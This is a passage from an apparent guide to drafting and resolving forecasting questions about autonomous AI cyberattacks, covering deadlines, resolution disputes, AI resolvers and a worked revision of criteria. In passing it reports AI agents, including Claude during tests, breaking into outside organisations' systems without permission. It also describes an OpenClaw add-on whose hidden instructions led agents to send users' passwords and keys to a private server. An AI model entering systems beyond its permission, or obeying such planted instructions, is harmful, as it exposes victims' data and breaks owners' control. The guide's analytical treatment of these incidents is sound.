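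Some evidence suggests that a constant rate is a reasonable starting point. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compared the timing implied by Polymarket prices for geopolitical conflicts with a forecast that kept the same overall probability but assumed a constant daily chance. The market's timing was only about 9% better on a logarithmic score, and the uncertainty was large enough that it might have been no better. The study did not cover cyberattacks, so it is only a rough guide.

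In the RAND question, all the conditions had to be met before 1 July 2026, apparently including the attribution to a state, so an attack in May that a government blamed on a state in July would not have counted. The criteria had no start date, so an attack from 2024 might have counted. The question also resolved on the day it closed, which left no time for late reports. Manifold's $100 million question requires the incident to happen in 2026 and be publicly documented by 31 December, so an incident late in December has little chance of counting. One trader asked whether an incident from before the market opened would count if it came to light later, and was told that anything from 2026 would.

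Anthropic's incidents show how much the deadline for reports can matter. Suppose a question had asked whether an AI developer's agent would break into an outside organisation's systems during a test in the first half of 2026. Claude did so in January and April, but Anthropic published its accounts on 30 July and 9 September. Neither incident would have counted if the report had to appear by 30 June, but both would have counted if the question had allowed another 90 days for reports.

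A clause on dates could read:

> The attack must begin on or after the opening date and before the deadline. If the sources give only a range of dates, the whole range must fall inside this window. A qualifying source must publish its account no later than 90 days after the deadline. Forecasting closes at the deadline.

The disadvantage is that forecasters may wait three more months for a No, although a Yes can come as soon as a qualifying report appears.

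### Several deadlines for one event

A yes-or-no question with one deadline combines two forecasts, whether something will happen and when. Fan and colleagues separate them with a deadline ladder, a set of questions that differ only in their deadlines. One week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket traders gave a strike a 20% chance by 28 February, 63% by 31 March and 75% by the end of the year. Someone who saw only the first price would have concluded that a strike was unlikely, but traders mostly expected one and were unsure of the date.

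The same study suggests that forecasters should not expect much precision about dates. Only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. One day before the events became public, the median price was 10% for contracts that expired within a day of the event, and 78% for those that expired at least 90 days after it. A short deadline on a cyber question may therefore produce a low forecast even when the crowd expects an attack.

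A ladder can also expose weak forecasts. On Manifold's $1 billion question, traders gave 53% by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. If no such incident happens before 2029, these prices imply a 4% chance of one in 2029 and, if there is still none, a 36% chance in 2030. Such a jump is hard to justify and is more likely due to thin trading. A ladder also lets a creator annul one year and keep the others, as this creator planned to do for any year whose incidents were all borderline.

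A question about when an event will happen needs to let forecasters account for the chance that it never does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that its major event would occur by 2050, and then for the date if it does occur. The median superforecaster (superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records) gave the event a 70% chance by 2050 and, if it occurs, a 50% chance of occurring by 2035. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 35% chance by 2035. Someone who saw only the conditional answer might have thought the chance by 2035 was 50%.

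### Counts, totals and levels of severity

If forecasters expect three qualifying attacks in a year, the formula gives a 95% chance of at least one and about an 18% chance of five or more. Even a yes-or-no question can therefore remain useful once attacks are common, if its threshold is five attacks instead of one.

A resolver can settle a question about total dollar losses by looking up an official figure, without defining an incident or judging individual attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But the FBI total includes crimes that involve no AI, and it could rise simply because more victims report them.

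Worldwide totals make poor thresholds because the estimates differ so widely. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) considers how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to add $1 billion or $10 billion of damage, and the answer depends on the baseline. An extra $1 billion is about 5% of the losses reported to the FBI, but well under 1% of the hundreds of billions that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites for cybercrime as a whole. It is about 0.01% of the $10.5 trillion a year projected in the background to Manifold's copy of the language-model question. The resolution of a question about whether AI will "increase cybercrime by 10%" would therefore depend almost entirely on which baseline the resolver picked.

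Graded severity works like a deadline ladder, but with levels of harm instead of dates. A draft Metaculus question, *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause at least the...*, has five levels, from 100 deaths to 1 million. The pair of Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions has two, with forecasts of 80% for the smaller disaster and 40% for the larger. Any event that meets the higher thresholds also meets the lower ones, so these forecasts imply a 50% chance of the larger disaster if at least the smaller one happens. For cyberattacks, the lowest level should be plausibly reachable within the window. Otherwise every level will probably resolve No, and nobody will learn which forecasters judged the smaller attacks correctly.

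### Splitting a joined question

RAND could have asked three nested questions in place of one:

1. Will a cyberattack disrupt infrastructure in a listed country?
2. Will a state-linked group carry out such an attack?
3. Will a credible report describe one of those state-linked attacks as AI-assisted?

The two invented forecasters would agree on the first question, at 95%, and on the third, at 4%. They would clearly disagree on the second, at about 29% and 6%. The results would also be more informative. If only the third question resolved No, states had disrupted infrastructure but no report had mentioned AI. If the second and third both resolved No, nobody had linked a disruptive attack to a state. A fourth question, about AI-assisted attacks by anyone, would have covered criminals.

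Conditional questions are another way to link forecasts. Metaculus' *When will agentized-LLMs first cause harm?* (2023) was part of a pair in which people gave one date assuming that an AI agent would improve itself by July 2023, and another assuming that none would. The title omits the words "reported" and "significant", which appear in question 16860, so anyone who forecast from the title alone may have had an earlier and smaller event in mind. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* describes a survey about worms that cause at least $10 billion of damage, assuming that AI lets many moderately skilled attackers write the most powerful kind of exploit. Conditional forecasts like these separate what AI makes possible from what attackers then do with it, but nobody can score a forecast whose condition never comes true.

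A writer can also split the harm itself. Murray and colleagues model the yearly damage from one type of attack as the product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nine cybersecurity experts who estimated how AI would change these factors disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chances of success. Asking separate questions about the number of attacks and the damage from each would direct more forecasting effort to where the experts disagreed most.

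The drawback of splitting is that each extra question needs its own criteria and enough people to forecast it. The RAND question drew 67 forecasters in six months, and some of them might not have answered three more. If a platform can run only two questions, the joined one and a version without the AI condition would be a good choice. Dividing the first forecast by the second gives the crowd's estimate of how likely AI is to play a part if a state disrupts infrastructure.

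## Resolving the question and settling disputes

Even when the criteria are carefully drafted, someone has to apply them to an incident the writer didn't foresee. Platforms give this job to different people, and the choice can change how a question resolves. In February 2026, two large prediction markets disagreed about a few minutes of live television that millions of people had watched.

### Who decides

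Only Metaculus staff can resolve public questions on the site, so writers can't reserve the decision for themselves or give it to another user. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it thinks they are important enough.

A question about AI intrusions could easily exceed this limit. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert forecaster, even with help from AI, took an average of 13 minutes per question to carefully resolve 100 questions, mostly about current affairs. The hardest took up to 55 minutes. A resolver who had to read both Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts and decide whether anybody had steered the agents would probably need longer, and counting a year's intrusions would take longer still. The writer can reduce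 the work by naming the sources to check, or explain in the submission why the question is worth the effort.

Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site. The council is one or more named people who choose the answer that best fits the criteria. A council of experts suits conditions that need technical judgement, such as whether an attack would have been impossible without AI, but forecasters then have to predict the experts' opinions as well as the event.

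On Manifold, a market's creator normally resolves it. Traders can ask what the creator meant, but they depend on the creator's patience and honesty. In Manifold's *What will happen during the first run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), the creator warned that they would cancel any answer "annoying to resolve". Creators can also trade in their own markets. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a creator who kept buying Yes while other traders worried that he would declare a false Yes and collect the winnings. Manifold's staff promised to correct the resolution if he did, so that traders could bet on the event and not on the chance of fraud.

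Kalshi's own staff resolve its markets by comparing the outcome with sources named in advance, and they send ambiguous cases to an Outcome Review Committee (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*).

Polymarket leaves the decision to people outside the company, in several steps:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond as security.
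2. Other people have a limited time, often two hours, to challenge it by putting up money of their own. If nobody does, the answer is final.
3. After a challenge, somebody may propose an answer again, and people may challenge that one too.
4. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, with more weight for those who hold more of it. The vote takes two to four days, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings.

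Each voter therefore does best by voting with the majority. This should favour the truth, because the correct answer is usually the one that voters expect others to choose. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a case where this failed. In March 2025, some traders wanted Polymarket's question on whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States to resolve Yes. They waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then argued that an apparent agreement in February counted. With two minutes left, an employee arrived and recommended No. Voters almost always follow such recommendations, but they no longer had time to switch, so the staff changed their recommendation to Yes, and 99% of the vote went to Yes.

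The speed of this process is a problem for cyber questions. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026. An answer proposed that day could have become final within hours, and even a four-day vote would have ended before OpenAI identified itself as the operator on 21 July. Metaculus can change a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time, but it demands stronger evidence from people who first complain about unclear criteria after the question has closed.

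### AI resolvers

Bosse and colleagues also built a resolver from AI agents. Three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each question, and if they disagreed, a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, broke the tie. On the 100 questions the expert had resolved, the system made four mistakes: one false Yes, one false No, and two answers to questions the expert would have annulled. The researchers estimate its error rate at 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

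The system rarely annulled anything. It cancelled five of 1,499 questions, or 0.3%, while the expert cancelled three of 100.

It also had difficulty establishing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists. The Gemini agents found no reports of this and took that as evidence that it had not happened. Bosse and colleagues consider this inference reasonable for an attack on Greenland but not for an entry in an official list. A lack of reports is similarly weak evidence that a small AI intrusion did not happen. Evidence of the intrusion may also be in a long PDF or behind a search form, and the agents had trouble with both.

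Using several models helps only a little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kota gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already resolved. A vote weighted by the models' confidence matched Kalshi's answer 83.43% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best single model. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models dropped correct answers in favor of wrong ones that other models gave confidently.

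All three models gave the same answer with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. This implies an accuracy of about 71% on the rest. A platform could therefore let AI resolve the questions on which the models confidently agree and send the others to people. The others would probably include most questions about cyber incidents in which the human role is unclear.

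Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested models on 259 Polymarket markets where somebody had formally challenged the answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final ruling in 232 of them (89.58%). This score measures agreement with the ruling rather than accuracy, so a model that answered No on the mineral deal would count as wrong. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each ruling, but a model searching the web might still have found later reports.

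All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well do better, but they would still have to interpret unclear rules.

### Zelenskyy's suit

One of Polymarket's best-known disputes was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Traders exchanged more than $200 million of shares. Zelenskyy then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the jacket and trousers didn't match. People proposed both Yes and No, and others challenged both, before the UMA vote settled on No. Traders who had bought Yes complained that a few large token holders had too much power, but UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

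The word "suit" was undefined. According to Astral Codex Ten, the voters were supposed to respect both their own earlier rulings and the consensus of the media, but the two conflicted. When Zelenskyy had worn a smart jacket to the Pope's funeral, most news organisations avoided the word "suit", and the voters decided that the jacket wasn't one. Over the following months, journalists began to use the word. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

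A question that resolves Yes when credible media call an attack "autonomous" has the same fault, since journalists may change how they use the word while the question is open. The writer of the suit question could have required a jacket and trousers of the same cloth. Similarly, the writer of a cyber question can list the human decisions that disqualify an attack from counting as autonomous.

### Cardi B's performance

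On 8 February 2026 the rapper Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. She danced and seemed to sing or mouth the words, but she had no microphone. Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on whether she would "perform".

*Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) reproduces Kalshi's contradictory rules for a market on that question. One passage counted "dancing" as performing, while another excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". Kalshi's staff judged the outcome ambiguous and used a rule that let them pay both sides at the last price before they paused trading. Each Yes share received 26 cents and each No share received 74 cents.

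Traders did not get back what they had paid. Someone who had bought Yes at 10 cents gained 16 cents a share, and someone who had bought No at 90 cents lost 16 cents a share, although nobody had established that she performed. One user complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of such markets, and sought about $3,700. According to Steptoe, a law firm, the CFTC responded that prediction markets write their own rulebooks.

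Polymarket's rules had the opposite fault. They required Cardi B to perform "live and in person" but didn't define performing. Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket later added a note that taking part without singing was enough. Some traders said the note appeared only after the show. The market first resolved to Yes, and traders disputed this. Steptoe gives the final result as Yes.

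It was also unclear whether Cardi B had sung or only mouthed the words. Proof that she sang would probably have settled both markets, but if she had only danced, Kalshi's two passages would still have conflicted. A cyber question can contain a similar conflict if one sentence allows people to "supervise" an agent and another excludes any attack with "human oversight".

### The OpenClaw market

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. It came out in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot.

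The title of Manifold's market about OpenClaw suggested a bot copying itself, but the criteria were much easier to meet. Published security research, or something similar, had to demonstrate by the end of February 2026 that a bot had sent data out without a person instructing or approving it at that moment. A person could have set the bot up, and a proof of concept was enough. An archived copy of the page from 23 February shows a price of 67% and the traders' arguments, but not the creator's eventual decision.

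The traders who bought Yes pointed to several security firms that had described such thefts. In one case, somebody had published an add-on for the agent with hidden instructions to send passwords and keys to a private server. The agent's owner had installed the add-on but hadn't told the agent to send anything. Still, even one trader who had bought Yes thought it was difficult to prove that a bot had acted by itself and not at its operator's direction. Another commenter asked who defines proof, and how anybody could tell whether an agent was acting autonomously or a person was using it as a tool. Many of the commenters were AI agents, including some that claimed to run on OpenClaw.

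The criteria support a Yes because the add-on's author gave the instructions beforehand, not "at the time". Someone who read only the title would reasonably expect a No, since none of the traders' examples involved a bot copying itself to another machine. One trader who bought Yes named the creator's interpretation as the main risk, so the 67% was partly a forecast of how the creator would read the rules.

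The market's criteria also had no start date, and its background section already described agents sending data to outside servers, so the answer may have been Yes when trading opened. According to a line at the bottom, AI wrote the description. The creator may have wanted to know about self-copying bots and published rules for a different event without noticing. Writers who have an AI draft the criteria should compare them with the title before opening the question.

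### Which questions people dispute

Formal disputes are rare. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 529,408 Polymarket markets with a record of how they resolved. Somebody challenged the answer in 1,634 of them, or 0.31%. These markets accounted for 8.6% of the trading, perhaps because people are more likely to challenge an answer when more money is at stake.

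The rate varied widely with the source that decided the answer.

| What decides the answer | Markets disputed |
|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |
| Whether a public figure or news outlet mentions a keyword | 1.64% |
| Entertainment-industry reference, such as a box-office tracker | 3.79% (18 of 475 markets) |

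A question about AI intrusions is more like those in the bottom half of the table than those in the top half, because the resolver usually has to interpret what somebody wrote. Even so, people would probably challenge only a small percentage of such markets, since a formal challenge on Polymarket requires money. These figures don't include objections in the comments, which are free to make.

Mahrous and Di Pietro compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source, to separate the effect of the rules from that of the subject. They scored the rules' reading difficulty as a school grade, using a formula based on word and sentence length. Each extra grade was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Rules three grades harder would therefore have about 1.86 times the odds, which would raise a dispute rate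 of 0.31% to roughly 0.58%.

Markets with at least one clause about an unusual case, such as a postponement or a source that stops publishing, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among these markets, those whose clauses covered more of the possible cases had much lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that creators add a clause when they foresee trouble, so markets with clauses tend to be on riskier subjects, and that covering the subject more fully may then help. Their study can't establish that either the clauses or the reading level caused the difference. Still, a writer who has added one exception should look for others of the same kind.

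Wen and colleagues seem to contradict this. They gave four models the rules and dates of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed, and asked which ones people would dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from events outside the text, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation.

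Both results can be right, because the rules can change how often people dispute a group of markets without revealing which ones they will dispute. Mahrous and Di Pietro trained their statistical model on a very large number of past markets, using the subject, source and planned duration as well as the wording. It gave a disputed market a higher risk score than an undisputed one 78% of the time. But disputes are so rare that only about 1.7% of the markets in the riskiest 5% were disputed, and that group contained 27% of all disputes. Wen and colleagues gave the language models they tested only twelve examples and required a yes-or-no answer for each market. The poor results are evidence that those models couldn't identify risky rules, but not that the rules had no effect.

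Wen and colleagues are right that wording doesn't explain every dispute. Markets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise within 15 minutes leave almost nothing to interpret, yet people disputed 0.40% of them, slightly more than average. People may dispute a cyber question over its wording, because its terms are hard to define, or over the facts, which often change after the first report.

### Why errors matter most for rare events

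A resolver who is right 95% of the time sounds reliable, but on a question about a rare event, half of that resolver's Yes answers could be wrong. Suppose an event has probability p. If it happens, the resolver wrongly declares No with probability m, and if it doesn't, the resolver wrongly declares Yes with probability f. The chance that the question resolves Yes is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

With a true chance of 5% and a 5% error either way, this is

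0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

The chance of a Yes resolution is 9.5%, almost twice the chance of the event. As with false alarms from a detector of AI agents, this problem shrinks as the event becomes more common.

| True chance of the event | Chance of a Yes resolution | Share of Yes resolutions that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 23% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |

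A forecaster who knows about the errors gets the best expected score by reporting 9.5%, because the platform scores the forecast against the declared answer. A reader who takes 9.5% as the chance of an attack would overestimate the risk.

The error rate also depends on the event. Forecasters gave a 0.1% chance to a major AI attack on voting systems before 2025, so they must have thought a false Yes resolution was very unlikely. That is reasonable, because such an attack would be front-page news for weeks. It is much easier to misjudge a break-in at a medium-sized company by an agent that may have had human help.

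The two error rates are unlikely to be equal in cyber questions, because many attacks go unreported. Suppose the resolver misses 40% of real cases and wrongly declares Yes in 1% of cases where no qualifying incident occurred. A question with a true 5% chance of Yes then has about a 4% chance of resolving Yes. That is close to the true chance, but nearly a quarter of the Yes resolutions are false.

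Having a second person check every Yes takes little work. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a 5% chance of a true Yes, and the resolver gets 5% of answers wrong in each direction. About 95 would resolve Yes, half of them wrongly. If a second resolver with the same error rate checked only those 95, about 45 correct Yes answers and 2 wrong ones would remain. This works only if the two resolvers make different mistakes. Since the models in Kota's test often made the same mistakes, a person should check an AI's answer, preferably starting from the original sources.

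### Clarifying, annulling or ruling by intent

When the criteria are unclear, the resolver can explain them, cancel the question, apply the literal text, or decide according to what the writer meant, but someone loses in each case. In the OpenClaw market, for example, one trader might have read the title and bought No, while another read the criteria and bought Yes.

| What the creator does | Who loses |
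|---|---|
| Explains early on that sending data is enough | The No buyer, who can still sell, but at a lower price |
| Explains this after the evidence appears | The No buyer, who has no chance to react |
| Cancels the market and returns the money | The Yes buyer, who read the rules and gets no profit; readers, who get no answer |
| Applies the literal text | The No buyer |
| Decides that the market was about self-copying bots | The Yes buyer |

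A clarification does the least harm when few people have forecast and nothing relevant has happened yet. Metaculus is most willing to issue one when a question has recently opened, when its criteria conflict, or when more detail wouldn't change the meaning much. A clarification issued after the event is in effect a ruling on the outcome, which is why the traders who had bet against Cardi B objected to Polymarket's note.

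Annulling a question favors neither reading, but it is fairly common and wastes every forecaster's work. Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8% and estimate 4% for the questions their AI system wrote. The lower figure rests on three annulments in a sample of 100, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates may not really differ. Their questions also ran for less than three months, which left less time for problems to arise. All three questions were annulled for lack of data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of figures for one, and the permitted sources never published what the other two needed.

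The possibility of annulment can also distort forecasts. Suppose a question asks whether AI agents secretly carried out a particular breach, and the resolver will annul it if nobody finds out whether they did. The question will probably be scored only if the answer is Yes, so forecasters can safely answer 99% whatever they believe. Such a question needs a deadline after which it resolves No if no evidence has emerged.

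Applying a question's literal text makes its resolution predictable, but it can reward an answer that everyone knows to be wrong. Kalshi ran a market on how many people watched the Oscars, to be resolved when a major news source published a figure. *The New York Times* published one within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first, so traders who had correctly predicted the higher number lost. Under the same rule, a question about how many intrusions Claude had carried out would have resolved to three, the number Anthropic reported in July, even though Anthropic found a fourth in August.

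Ruling by intent avoids such results, but it favours people who know the writer or are good at guessing what the writer meant. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues for a mix of the two approaches. The commenter thinks Metaculus sometimes resolves questions on what most people would call a technicality, while the average Manifold market is far too vague. But the commenter also thinks many people wouldn't bother to write questions if every one had to be as precise as those on Metaculus.

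For a cyber question, the literal text should normally decide, because people often disagree about what "autonomous" was meant to cover. The writer can state in advance what happens when the text isn't enough:

> The resolver follows these criteria even if the title suggests something else. If the evidence published by the resolution date does not settle whether a condition was met, that condition counts as not met. If two reasonable readings of the criteria give different answers, the resolver annuls the question. Once somebody has reported an incident, the resolver may not clarify the criteria in a way that decides whether that incident counts. Anyone may object to a proposed answer within 14 days, and a person with no stake in the outcome must then review it.

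The second sentence makes the question more likely to resolve No incorrectly, but forecasters can allow for that, and the question still has a clear way to resolve No. On Metaculus, the writer would leave out the last sentence because the staff have the final say. Fourteen days would have been long enough for OpenAI to come forward about the Hugging Face incident, but Anthropic took six weeks to correct its July account.

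## A worked example: drafting, testing and revising one question

"Will there be an autonomous AI cyberattack in 2027?" has a date, but a resolver couldn't tell which events should count. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, where Bosse and colleagues built their AI resolver, gives a simpler example of the same fault. "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these might come months apart.

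On a loose reading, the answer to the cyberattack question is also almost certainly Yes. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used or may have used AI. It classes 25 of them as attacks that the AI ran on its own. At least 12 of those 25 date from 2026, because the tally has only 13 attacks from earlier years that an AI ran wholly or partly by itself.

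### The first draft

A writer's first complete version might look like this.

> Title: Will an AI agent carry out an autonomous cyberattack in 2027?
>
> Background: In 2026 several companies reported that AI agents had attacked computer systems with little or no human help.
>
> Criteria: The question resolves Yes if all five conditions hold.
> 1. An AI agent attacks an organisation's computer systems without permission.
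> 2. No person takes part during the attack.
> 3. The attack is not part of a test.
> 4. A credible source reports the attack.
> 5. The attack happens in 2027.
>
> Fine print: People may build and start the agent.
>
> Sources: AI companies, security firms, government agencies and major news organisations.
>
> Dates: The question opens on 1 January 2027. It closes and resolves on 31 December 2027.
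>
> Fallback: If nobody has reported such an attack by then, the question resolves No.
>
> Resolver: The platform's staff.

To test the draft, suppose that each of the six incidents had happened in 2027 and that the same accounts had appeared before the end of that year.

| Incident | Answer | Clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | No | 2: people approved key steps |
| JADEPUFFER | Unclear | 2: a person chose the victim, and may have done more |
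| Hugging Face | Unclear | 3: the agents were taking a test, but Hugging Face was not part of it |
| Taiwan | Unclear | 2: the accounts leave open whether anyone approved steps |
| Spain | Unclear | 4: the data protection agency relayed an account it had not verified |
| exploit_agent | Unclear | 2: Google's claim covers getting in, but not what came after |

The draft gives a clear answer for only one of the six, although each of its clauses looks reasonable alone.

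### Revising the unclear clauses

Clause 2 should list the human decisions that disqualify an attack and say during what period they count. The revision below ends that period when the agent gains access to the target, because more sources can establish what happened up to that point. The disadvantage is that an attack still counts if a person takes over afterwards. Clause 3 should exclude only victims who had agreed to a test, and clause 4 should specify what the source must have seen.

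> 1. **Entry.** In 2027 an AI agent entered an organisation's systems without the organisation's permission, and itself chose at least some of the steps it used to get in.
> 2. **Steering.** From the agent's first action against the organisation until it got in, no person chose, approved or corrected what it did next.
> 3. **Evidence.** A source that has seen the agent's instructions, logs or software has said that nobody steered it, in those or equivalent words.
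> 4. **Doubt.** A condition counts as not met if the published evidence leaves it in doubt.

| Incident | Answer | Clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | No | Steering: people approved the exploitation |
| JADEPUFFER | No | Evidence: Clark saw the agent's commands, but not its instructions |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Entry: Hugging Face had not agreed to a test |
| Taiwan | No | Evidence: no published statement that nobody steered the agents |
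| Spain | No | Evidence: the agency had only the victim's account |
| exploit_agent | Yes | Steering: Google reported nobody in the loop up to entry |

The table no longer has any unclear cells, but this is only a limited improvement, because the doubt clause would turn unclear cells into No in any draft. Three of the four Nos are due to missing evidence, and only the espionage campaign fails because of what people are known to have done. Manifold's question about restricted high-risk systems has a softer version of this rule, in which the creator judges borderline cases in good faith and tends not to count thinly documented ones.

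The evidence clause can also exclude the plainest statement available. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) says of the July intrusion, "No human directed the attack." That sentence would count only if the alliance, an industry association, had seen the records itself. The answer is still Yes because of OpenAI's own report.

A source doesn't have to publish its records. SmartBrief's *The agentic shift* recounts that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign for lacking "actionable intelligence". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company was sharing details privately. If the question accepts reports of this kind, the resolver has to take more on trust.

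### A clearer rule that lets in too much

"Entered" is still vague. It might or might not cover an agent that uses a stranger's access token or exploits a flaw in a booking form. A writer could borrow an official definition instead. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a guide from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, quotes a definition of "cybersecurity incident" that includes any violation of a system's acceptable use policies.

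This makes some hard cases easy, since the resolver only has to read the policy. But a shopping agent opening one page on a website that bans bots would now count too. Nobody steered it to that page, and the company that runs it has the logs. The question could resolve Yes within minutes of the new year, and the answer wouldn't help anyone worried about break-ins.

The repair is to describe what the agent must do on the victim's systems.

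> The agent ran its own commands or programs on the organisation's computers, or used somebody else's account or key there. Breaking a website's terms of use is not enough.

Under the revised question, the case of the stranger's token counts, but the shopping agent case does not. Based on the published account, the gym booking doesn't count either, because the agent exploited a flaw in the booking software but didn't take over an account or run its own code on the server. The answers for the six incidents stay the same.

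### Two readers and ten cases

Writers tend to read their own clauses the way they meant them, so someone else has to test the wording. Two readers can separately code ten cases from the same documents. The ten are the original six plus four more: the Cairn campaign, Claude's break-ins during tests, and two from news reports. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a warning from India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers research by the security firm TrendAI.

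The codings below are invented. The word in brackets is the clause that the reader gave as the reason for a No.

| Case | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | No (steering) | No (steering) |
| JADEPUFFER | No (evidence) | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | No (evidence) | No (evidence) |
| Spain | No (evidence) | No (entry) |
| exploit_agent | Yes | Yes |
| Cairn | Yes | No (steering) |
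| Claude during tests | Yes | Yes |
| Indian payments | No (steering) | No (steering) |
| CyberStrikeAI | No (evidence) | No (evidence) |

The readers agree on eight cases out of ten, so their raw agreement is 0.8. But two people who answered at random would also agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each reader says Yes. Both readers said Yes to four cases and No to six. By chance they would both say Yes 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both say No 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so pₑ is 0.52 and

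κ = (0.8 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These readers' kappa was a little over halfway between 0 and 1.

The correction matters most when few cases qualify. Suppose each reader had said Yes to only one case, and they had picked different ones. They would have agreed on the other eight cases, all Nos, but disagreed on the two that could resolve the question. Their raw agreement would still be 0.8, but pₑ would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa would be about −0.11.

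For comparison, two identically prompted AI agents in the study by Bosse and colleagues disagreed on 70 of 1,499 questions (95.3% raw agreement). If each answered Yes about 29% of the time, as the full system did, kappa was about 0.89. Two copies of one model probably share many misreadings, so a kappa that high would be harder for two people to reach.

Ten cases are too few to measure kappa precisely. With a standard approximation, the 95% range for the estimate of 0.58 is roughly 0.07 to 1. The readers' reasons are more useful than the number, and problems in three of the ten cases are enough that this draft should be revised.

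On JADEPUFFER, Reader B mistakenly counted Clark's captured commands as the agent's "logs". The press coverage makes this mistake easy. The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) describes the attack as having "no human directly steering" it, which is almost the wording of the clause. The final version therefore specifies the operator's or provider's logs.

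On Cairn, Reader B gave weight to a news report that the agents "mostly" worked on their own, while Reader A looked for one company that the agents had entered without help. The writer had intended Reader A's test and made it explicit in the final version.

The readers gave the same answer on Spain, but for different reasons. Reader B assumed that a person had supplied the password, so the agent hadn't chosen any steps to get in. If an investigator later confirmed that nobody had steered the agent, only Reader A would switch to Yes. A new sentence about supplied passwords settles this.

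The writer should revise a draft whenever two readers with the same documents give different answers, or the same answer for different reasons, even if kappa is high. If they differ only because one of them missed a document, the wording may be fine. A revised draft needs new readers and some new cases, since the old cases shaped the text. As another easy check, FutureSearch suggests having AI agents forecast the question and then reading their reasoning. If the reasoning is mostly about what the question means, the criteria are too loose.

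Some drafts aren't worth repairing. Bosse and colleagues' system wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after checking them for quality, ambiguity and duplicates.

### From one question to three

Under the revised rules, up to six operators would have qualified in 2026: the four organisations whose agents broke into real systems during tests, the Cairn hacker, and whoever ran exploit_agent. If forecasters expect six again in 2027, the chance of at least one qualifying operator is 99.8%, so a threshold of one is useless.

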